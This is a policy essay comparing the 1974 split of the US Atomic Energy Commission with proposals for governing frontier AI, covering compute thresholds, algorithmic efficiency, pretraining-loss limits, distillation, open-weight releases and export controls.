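# Why frontier AI resists a nuclear-style split between civilian and weapons programs

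## What the 1974 law separated and what it left together

A few private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The same model can serve a hospital, a software firm and an air force without modification. That worries people who design government oversight, and many of them look for a precedent in nuclear energy, where the same physics produced both a civilian industry and a weapon. The American precedent dates from October 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and divided its work between two new agencies. Congress gave the regulation of nuclear power to one agency and left its development in the other, along with the rest of civilian energy research and the weapons program. The law is commonly misread as having put civilian nuclear work in one agency and weapons work in the other.

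A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the company that made it. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers often count it in arithmetic operations. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's skill without copying its weights. Dual-use describes anything useful for both civilian and military or harmful purposes. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

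### Three jobs in one agency

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave it the Army's wartime bomb program. The commission was civilian, but at first it worked mainly on weapons. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could own reactors under license. The AEC now also had to encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from that industry's accidents, and these two jobs conflicted.

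According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation up to 1962, the AEC kept trying to make reactors safe enough without imposing rules that might hold back a young industry. That aim was defensible while there was hardly an industry to regulate, but it became harder to defend once utilities were ordering reactors by the dozen.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations reported in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that the country had 104 nuclear plants in 1969 and 247 in 1974, counting those in operation, under construction, under review and on order. Regulation accounted for $9 million of the $239 million the AEC spent on regulation and civilian reactor development in 1969, or 3.8 percent, and $54 million of $386 million in 1974, or 14 percent. About 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees worked in its Regulatory Division, which the committee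 called "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

The agency's structure mattered as much as the money. The AEC's commissioners oversaw both halves of the agency, and according to the committee, their development duties outweighed their regulatory ones many times over. They therefore left daily regulation to a single Director of Regulation, who supervised licensing, inspection and rule-writing. The regulators had no safety research staff of their own. The 54 people who managed safety research for them worked on the development side, and outside contractors did the research itself, mostly in AEC laboratories.

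The committee wrote of "growing criticism" that the AEC's two roles were in basic conflict, and its figures show a small regulator inside a large developer. This is reason to suspect that the AEC bent its safety decisions to please the industry, but it isn't proof. One of the worst findings the committee reported had a different cause. An internal AEC study had judged the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate", and one reason given was that the regulators themselves put reactor safety ahead of preventing theft. Making the regulator independent would not fix that, and the committee proposed a separate bureau to address it.

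Still, confidence in the AEC was declining. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against it in the Calvert Cliffs case, so the government had to file an environmental impact statement before starting work on its project to build breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. In a blog post on its origins, the NRC (2014) recalls a congressman's remark that the AEC had begun "falling apart".

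### How an energy crisis split the AEC

The 1974 law grew out of a plan to reorganize energy research as well as criticism of the AEC's double role. The first version of the plan, which President Nixon proposed in 1971, would have created a Department of Natural Resources to set policy and funding for the AEC's research, while the commission kept its operating functions and its identity. On June 29, 1973, Nixon proposed breaking up the AEC instead. An Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over the research and operating programs, and a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would take over licensing.

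After the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, Nixon used a televised address on November 7 to ask Congress to take up the research agency separately from the disputed plan for a new department, so that it could pass quickly. The Senate committee held hearings from December to March. On May 29, 1974, it voted ten to none for a version that made the regulatory half much stronger than the administration had asked for. The original bill would have turned the sitting AEC commissioners into the new regulatory commission and kept the Regulatory Division as it was. The committee wanted new Senate confirmation for every member and a research staff that answered to the regulators.

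President Ford signed the bill on October 11, 1974. A budget office memo sent to him the day before, in the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), listed the bill's three major purposes: to gather scattered energy research into one agency, to separate the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation ("a reform long sought by many groups"), and to create a council to coordinate energy policy. The memo did not list separating weapons work from civilian work as a major purpose.

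### Where the AEC's work went

The U.S. Congress's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* mainly separated the AEC's regulatory functions from its other functions, rather than civilian work from military work. It transferred everything the AEC did to the head of ERDA, except as the Act provided otherwise. The principal exception was "licensing and related regulatory functions", which went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Act explicitly transferred the AEC's Division of Military Application and Division of Naval Reactors to ERDA.

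| What the AEC had done | Who did it from January 1975 |
|---|---|
| Licensing and safety regulation of civilian reactors and nuclear materials | NRC |
| Development of civilian reactors, fusion research, uranium enrichment | ERDA |
| Design, development and production of nuclear weapons | ERDA |
| Reactors for naval ships | ERDA |
| Production of plutonium, tritium and highly enriched uranium | ERDA |
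| Safety of the weapons plants and laboratories | ERDA |
| Control of secret nuclear information | ERDA |

When the two agencies opened on January 19, 1975, ERDA was much larger than the NRC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations had expected 5,988 permanent AEC positions to move to ERDA. Some energy programs from other departments also joined ERDA, and it began with 7,222 people, according to *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982). The budget office, in its memo in the White House file, estimated that the NRC would have about 1,900 employees. It expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion for the fiscal year and the NRC about $140 million, a ratio of thirty to one.

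Despite its name, ERDA combined energy programs with military work. In the Senate committee's breakdown for fiscal 1975, military development and production came to $1,542 million, about 37 percent of ERDA's planned spending and somewhat more than the $1,453 million for the AEC's civilian energy programs. One of ERDA's six assistant administrators was responsible for national security, and the other five for fossil fuels, nuclear energy, solar and geothermal energy, conservation, and environment and safety.

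The NRC got the independence that the AEC's regulators had lacked. Its five members serve fixed five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, and ERDA had to supply the research services the regulators asked for and give them physical access to its facilities.

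The 1974 Act gave the NRC little authority over ERDA's facilities. Section 202 let it license only four kinds: demonstration breeder reactors, other new demonstration reactors, and two classes of storage facility for high-level radioactive waste. The NRC could license the reactors only if they supplied an electric utility's system or were used to show that a design was suitable for commercial use. Congress also stated in the Act that nothing in the NRC's mandate limited ERDA's responsibility for the safety of its own operations. After 1974, a single agency was therefore still both developer and safety regulator for the weapons complex. The reform that people cite as the model for nuclear oversight covered civilian nuclear work but very little weapons work.

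On October 1, 1977, ERDA merged with two other agencies to form the Department of Energy, and the weapons program moved there with it (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

### The study of moving the weapons work

Congress considered separating civilian and weapons work but postponed the decision. Some members doubted that an agency responsible for finding new energy sources should also be in charge of nuclear bombs. In section 307(b) of the Act, Congress told the ERDA Administrator to work with the Secretary of Defense on a "thorough review" of whether to move the functions concerning military application and secret nuclear data to the Defense Department or another agency. The report was due within a year of the Administrator's taking office.

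The job fell to Robert Seamans, a former Secretary of the Air Force and the first head of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The resulting ERDA study, *Funding and management alternatives for ERDA military application and Restricted Data functions*, appeared in January 1976 and ran to 105 pages plus nine appendices, three of them classified. Besides warheads, it covered naval propulsion reactors, nuclear power systems for spacecraft, military power reactors, the production of plutonium, tritium and highly enriched uranium, and the control of nuclear secrets. The study considered the weapons complex and its other activities together, assessed whether a change in management or funding was feasible and desirable, and covered the non-weapons defense programs in a separate chapter.

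Seamans recommended leaving the weapons work where it was, for what Buck describes as two main reasons. Seamans judged that splitting management and funding between agencies would damage the weapons program. The weapons laboratories were also unusually good at non-nuclear energy research, which the country badly wanted during an oil crisis. Moving the weapons work to the Pentagon would have put that research at risk or required dividing the laboratories.

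An agency's finding that it should keep more than a third of its own budget warrants a little wariness, but the Secretary of Defense, whose department stood to gain the program, made the same recommendation. The second reason is more interesting for thinking about AI. Both sides benefited from the same pool of experts and equipment, and the study concluded that the cost of dividing it was too high.

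The study proposed some formal separation instead of a new agency. The weapons program would have a budget separate from the energy budget, and the Assistant Administrator for National Security would make sure that weapons work had priority in the laboratories and production plants. But the Assistant Administrator for Nuclear Energy would oversee the other defense programs, so the official in charge of civilian reactors would also direct military ones.

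On May 12, Ford (1976), in the *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Defense-Related Programs*, accepted the main conclusion that ERDA should continue to both fund and manage the defense programs. He promised only to consider separate budget ceilings for energy and defense. He committed more firmly to having the Defense Department revise its reports to Congress to list separately what ERDA spent on each new nuclear weapon or weapon system, so that Congress and the public could see the real cost of national defense. Ford also thought it desirable to review the arrangement after two or three years.

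The 1974 law gave Congress a clearer set of accounts but went no further in separating civilian from military work. The two still shared an agency, an administrator and laboratories.

### Three different separations

Much of the confusion about 1974 comes from using one word, "separation", for three arrangements that can exist without each other.

In 1974, Congress made a regulator–developer split for civilian nuclear power, giving safety regulation to a body that did not develop or promote the technology. Civilian and weapons work stayed together in ERDA, as they had been in the AEC, so there was still no civil–weapons split at the agency level.

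Civilian control of the weapons program is a separate issue, concerning who gives the orders. Congress chose a civilian commission over the Army in 1946 and took care to preserve civilian control in 1974. The head of ERDA had to come from civilian life and could not have served as a regular commissioned officer in the previous two years. The Senate committee had wanted five years. Under that civilian, the Director of Military Application had to be a serving general or admiral. Buck also sees the section 307(b) study as a sign of Congress's continuing concern over civilian control, since a transfer to the Pentagon would have ended the 1946 arrangement.

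Moving weapons work to the Defense Department would have separated it more cleanly from civilian energy work, but it would also have weakened civilian control of weapons. Sending the military uses of AI to a defense agency would involve a similar tradeoff.

### What marked off weapons work in practice

With no agency boundary between civilian and weapons nuclear work, four markers mainly distinguished the two: the material, the site and its owner, the secrecy of the information, and the declared purpose of the work.

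Material was the most physical marker separating civilian from weapons programs. Most commercial reactors of the 1970s burned uranium with too little of the fissile isotope to make a bomb, while weapons needed highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and technicians could measure the difference. The marker was imperfect because these reactors also made plutonium, which anyone with a reprocessing plant could extract for weapons. But extraction required a large, conspicuous chemical plant.

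Ownership of the site was even easier to observe. Utilities owned the power stations, and the government owned the weapons plants, though contractors ran them. The section 307(b) study had found that the laboratories did not fit this division neatly, since a weapons laboratory might also work on solar energy. Sandia Laboratories in Albuquerque, one of the weapons laboratories, began building a large solar test facility in early 1976.

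Restricted Data, a category that Congress created in 1946, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material for them, and the use of such material to produce energy. Unusually, this information is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret until officials act to release it. The inclusion of energy production extends the category beyond weapons. In the mid-1970s, the Energy Research and Development Administration's list of programs generating Restricted Data included laser fusion and nuclear explosives for nonmilitary uses alongside warheads. The secrecy rules thus firmly separated sensitive nuclear knowledge from other knowledge, rather than military work from civilian work, and a civilian researcher could easily be subject to them.

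Declared purpose filled some of the gaps. Section 202 is the clearest case, because the same reactor design might or might not need an NRC license depending on whether ERDA ran it to demonstrate a commercial product. Purpose is the weakest of the four markers, since an operator can change it without changing the machine. In nuclear work, purpose rarely had to separate civilian from military activity on its own, because the markers overlapped. A reactor that ERDA ran for military ends would usually also sit on a fenced government site staffed by people with clearances.

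### How nuclear technology and AI compare

Other technologies have fewer such markers. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), starts from the point that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label explains very little. It then compares technologies on two further questions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether military and civilian versions are produced differently, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one.

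The other, called integration, is how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration is higher when the technology performs more tasks and when each additional use costs less.

Their subject is arms control between states, and each property creates its own difficulty there. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look harder to catch a cheat. When the technology is everywhere, the inspectors will see much that is none of their business, such as other weapons or a company's trade secrets, and states refuse to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe coded twenty-four military technologies on both properties and compared the results with the history of arms control negotiations. Some of their placements:

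| | Few uses | Many uses throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Warships, military aircraft |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". For technologies there, states need intrusive inspection but cannot tolerate it, and negotiators have failed to reach agreements on almost all of them.

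Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear technology among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as the plutonium by-product suggests. They argue that nuclear arms control was still possible because the technology is expensive, has only a few uses, and is mostly kept in separate facilities. Inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or car industry, so states could accept inspections close enough to make up for the difficulty of telling the uses apart. Similarly, within the United States, the material and its purpose could mislead, but so few places handled the material that the government could own, fence or license them all.

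AI does not have that advantage. Vaynman and Volpe built their list from weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. A general AI model most resembles these enabling technologies. They expected most of the technologies they excluded to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and AI meets nearly all of their criteria for both. The weights on a defense contractor's server can be identical to those on a bank's. A single training run produces the model for both, and conversion may take no more than a new set of instructions. Once somebody has paid for the training, each further use is cheap, so civilian and military uses both multiply. That puts frontier AI in the dead zone, at the opposite end of the integration scale from nuclear technology.

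Fear of disclosing companies' secrets probably matters less in domestic law, because a government can order its own companies to accept inspection but cannot order a rival state to do so. The fear remains for military secrets, because a civilian regulator who examines a model's military uses will learn things that the armed forces would rather keep to themselves. Legal power to inspect is also of limited help when the inspector cannot tell from the model itself whether it is civilian or military.

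Technologies can move between these categories, and rockets are the best example. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American intelligence analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The visible difference came from choices made by engineers and generals, not from a change in the physics of rockets. For AI to make a similar move, outsiders would need to be able to check some difference in the hardware, the model or the way people use it.

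## Looking for a controlled material: fissile stock and computing power

Fissile material was the one marker of nuclear weapons work that inspectors could weigh. People who want to govern AI in a similar way usually choose computing power as the counterpart, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce and expensive chips. Chips are a good guide to who can build a frontier model, but not to whether the model is a weapon.

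### Why uranium and plutonium work as a boundary

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction on its own, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and that share largely determines what the uranium can be used for.

| Share of uranium-235 | What it is or does |
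|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium, as it comes out of the ground |
| About 3–5% | Fuel for most power reactors |
| 20% | The line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
| About 90% | Weapons grade; also fuel for US naval reactors and some research reactors |

Governments set the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent because a bomb made from uranium at that level would need hundreds of kilograms of it, which makes the design impractical. But uranium's usefulness for weapons changes gradually on both sides of that line. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, for example, averaged about 80 percent enrichment, below what engineers now call weapons grade.

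Most of the enrichment work also comes early. If a plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, then by the standard formula for enrichment effort, reaching 4 percent takes about three-fifths of the work of reaching 90 percent, for the same amount of uranium-235 in the product. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths. A country with a stock just under the 20 percent line has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

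The other route to a bomb is reprocessed plutonium. For both routes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures are also conventions, and they allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

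A country can run an ordinary nuclear power industry without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so an inspector who finds either activity has good reason to ask questions. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) overstates this point by describing both activities as having "no peaceful purpose". France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and civilian research reactors have run on weapons-grade uranium.

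Inspectors can check a plant's stock of fissile material because matter is conserved. The operator adds what came into the plant to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a measurement of what is there. If the two differ by more than the instruments' error, some material may have gone missing. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors use this method in civilian plants in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody has moved material to military use.

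Measurement error limits the method. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Still, nobody can copy plutonium, so any theft reduces the stock. Governments can also make fissile material unusable in weapons. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel that American power stations burned.

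### Chips as the nearest equivalent

The argument for treating compute the same way starts with its supply chain, which has a narrower bottleneck than the uranium trade has ever had. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An American company, NVIDIA, dominates chip design. The defense-policy scholars Horowitz and Kahn describe these three companies' positions in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), although they reject the nuclear comparison.

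Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and notes that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers. With cooling, 100,000 recent chips draw more than 100 megawatts, enough that a power company would notice.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the number of operations in a training run as the trigger for intervention. The paper argues that developers can estimate this number before a run begins, while tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once a model exists and can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. It would back the trigger with a registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits built into the hardware.

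Barnett describes a possible full regime in which governments would ban training above a set number of operations, move every sizable cluster into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory onward. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, and rival states would check one another's compliance. People could keep running existing models that were not themselves catastrophically dangerous.

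Governments have already used thresholds of this kind, with much milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

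Compute is scarce, countable and hard to make, but a chip has no equivalent of enrichment. Export rules sort chips by speed, which gives some indication of how large a model the owner could train but not of what the model is for. The same chips train chatbots, weather models and targeting systems, and then run all three.

A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it is the equipment and a model's weights are the product. Inspectors of a centrifuge plant can sample the uranium and measure how close it is to bomb material. Inspectors of a data center would find a very large file of numbers, which they could not test in the same way to learn how dangerous the model is. Training also does not use up chips, so even a perfect inventory of chips would not show which models had been trained on them.

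### How fast the requirement falls

The "significant quantity" of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades because the physics does not change. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year as researchers find better algorithms and training data. The faster it falls, the sooner any compute threshold stops being useful.

Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. One is to choose a level of ability, find successive models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the required compute fell. Ho and colleagues use this method to check their main results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), grouping models into bands of similar ability and looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and release date across many systems.

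The results vary a lot. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists central estimates from threefold to twentyfold a year. Its author's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study, and Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

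These estimates all rest on thin data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a few unusual pairs of models can distort the trend. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which naively implies an improvement by a factor of 5¹², or more than two hundred million, per year. The estimates also mostly leave out the later stages of training, the source of much recent progress. Tenfold is the best single figure available, but it is a guess by someone who has read all the studies, and threefold is a cautious alternative.

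Even the cautious figure is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes 10²⁶ / rᵗ operations. With r = 3, the requirement falls 81-fold in four years, to about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

| Assumed yearly fall | Operations required after four years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
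| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10²² | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

The bottom row is included only to show how wide the uncertainty is, because a fiftyfold fall four years running is hard to believe. The threefold row is enough for the argument. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for a good chip of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, which only a few companies could manage. A university consortium or a mid-sized firm could manage a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would occupy about 400 chips for the same time.

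A fixed threshold also covers too many models as training runs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the leading runs in four years will be about 600 times larger, and many unremarkable models will exceed the threshold, though some dangerous ones will still fall below it.

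Regulators could respond by changing the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, and lower it whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute. The AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without going back to Parliament. Revisions would keep the threshold current, but if the requirement fell from 32,000 chips to 400, regulators would have to watch far more owners, and the smaller sites are much easier to hide. Barnett concludes that compute controls would eventually become infeasible if the efficiency gains continued, and that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict the research itself.

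The erosion may be slower than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), trained models of old and new designs at several scales and found that much of the gain depends on scale. In one comparison reported in Epoch AI's review, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By the paper's extrapolation, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

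If that is right, a small developer gets less out of the past decade's ideas than a large one, and further progress depends partly on ever larger runs, which would make compute a more durable control point. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions about frontier models rest on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data, which may be the larger part of the total gains and which a small developer can use. The finding is a reason to lean toward the lower rates in the table, but it does not justify a fixed threshold.

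### The loss figures of November 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which provides new evidence on how fast training is improving. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next.

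According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record of losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

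That figure does not belong in the table above. It measures how well models predict OpenAI's own code, and a company can lower its loss by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects without the compute figure for each model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment that attributes much of the recent speed-up in AI research to efficiency.

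In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. This fits the timing well, and gw treats it as the leading explanation but not as settled. If it is correct, the sevenfold pace is a burst and should not be extrapolated over several years. A burst may be worse for a regulator than a steady decline, because a threshold that officials review once a year could be badly out of date within months.

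Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) summarizes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss still works when training becomes more efficient, because a more efficient method lowers the loss for the same compute.

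Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would push companies toward training it does not cover, such as reinforcement learning.

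Loss also lacks compute's advantage of being measurable from outside. An outsider can count chips and estimate a data center's power supply, but only someone with access to the model can measure its loss. Both numbers measure a model's general capability, and a model with a low loss on computer code is as useful to a bank as to a military hacking unit.

### Copies, distillation and open weights

Controls on training are meant to keep a model from anyone who lacks the chips to train it, but they can do so only while the weights stay where the developer put them. Barnett puts the size of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a single cluster with only a few. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. For the same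 reason, no developer can prove to a suspicious rival that it has deleted every copy.

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without anyone copying a file, and it takes much less compute than training the same skills from raw data. In Epoch AI's example, the early language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for about 3 percent of the original training compute. A distilled model's compute count normally leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so the model can fall far below a threshold even when it depends on a teacher that far exceeded it. Because distillation needs a teacher, it helps followers catch up but does little to advance the frontier.

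Distillation has become a matter of dispute between countries. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek had seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less puzzling if the compute requirement falls severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek distilled heavily, but adds that distillation does not explain all of the Chinese catch-up. Any ability that spreads through distillation crosses the border as text in answers to ordinary requests, without any chips having to move.

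Open-weight releases make the copying legal and free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

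These gaps are not unusual. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days. Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

The true gap is probably wider because, as Raschka notes, companies hold back their strongest models for a time. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes the gap look smaller if the followers do it more. But even if the lag were twice as long, it would be well under a year for Kimi and about a year for Ergo. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the gap may have been smaller without those restrictions. Chinese developers have nevertheless released models that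 anyone can download and that match the American frontier of a few months before.

### The export-cartel argument

Horowitz and Kahn draw the strongest conclusion from facts like these, arguing that AI has no input that an export cartel could control. They see the international system against the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially such a cartel. Its members supply nuclear material to countries that want energy and refuse it to countries that want bombs, which works only if nobody else can get the material without them. They take reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China as evidence that even tight controls can be evaded. They also expect Chinese firms to learn to make comparable chips eventually, and sooner because export controls give them a reason to try.

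Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so keeping a country from its first bomb is worth a great deal of effort. AI's military value, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. If a model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for logistics, intelligence analysis and most autonomous systems, a state gains little by going to great lengths to get the best chips, and denying it those chips achieves little.

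The argument about chip supply is the weaker one. Access to chips is currently easier to restrict than access to uranium ore, and Barnett notes that new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so "temporary" control could last long enough to matter. The argument about followers is harder to answer, and it has grown stronger since Horowitz and Kahn made it in June 2025, because the lag has stayed short while the models have become far more capable. Its one gap is that if some dangerous ability appears only at the frontier, a delay of three to six months gives defenders time to prepare, and a government might reasonably spend a lot to gain that time.

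Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable of more than sixty specialists were less categorical. They found the nuclear comparison informative but incomplete, and doubted that a body modeled on the IAEA would suit AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The meeting's policy options favored developing norms gradually over trying to create a ready-made equivalent of the nuclear system.

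### What a count of chips can tell a regulator

The cartel argument is about keeping a technology from other countries. A domestic regulator has the easier task of identifying which companies to visit, and compute works well for that. Only a few companies can assemble 30,000 or more advanced chips for months at a time, and their purchases leave records, so a regulator could use a threshold near the top of the range to find them before training begins. The regulator would miss followers who later distill the same ability, but that matters less here because it will by then have examined a model with that ability.

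The list would not show which of those companies was doing weapons work. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and one sells only to hospitals while the other also sells to an air force. Their chips, electricity bills and operation counts could be identical, and none of these would have to change if the first company signed a military contract the following year. Barnett hopes that monitors in data centers will become able to distinguish training a model from running it without revealing too much about either. That would help enforce a limit on training, but it would not identify the customer. As Klyman and Piliero put it, no "mode" separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, and the system that helps chemists design a drug could help someone else make a neurotoxin.

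Hardware does point to military work in one case, when a data center is on a military base. Barnett counts such sites among the hardest to bring into any tracking scheme, because armed forces may refuse to let anyone count what is inside. The fence and the owner mark the work as military, as they did at the nuclear weapons plants, but the chips could be the same ones a bank uses. An examiner has to test a model to find out whether it can help make a nerve agent.

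## Building a civilian model with dangerous abilities removed

If examiners can test a model for dangerous abilities, developers might try to build a civilian model without them. Civilians could use it freely, and a clean test result would mark it as civilian, much as low enrichment marks uranium as reactor fuel. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, suppress dangerous knowledge after training, or confine that knowledge to parts of the network that they can delete. In small models, researchers have used such methods to remove specialized factual knowledge with little loss of other abilities. General skills such as programming, which hacking depends on heavily, are much harder to remove.

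### Why one model has both kinds of ability

A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to find it, work out what triggers it, and check that the repair holds. An attacker needs the first two steps. Training a model to program well therefore teaches it much of what a hacker needs, whether or not the developer intends it. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Claude Mythos Preview model to hack. When it released the model to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026, it attributed the model's strong hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work.

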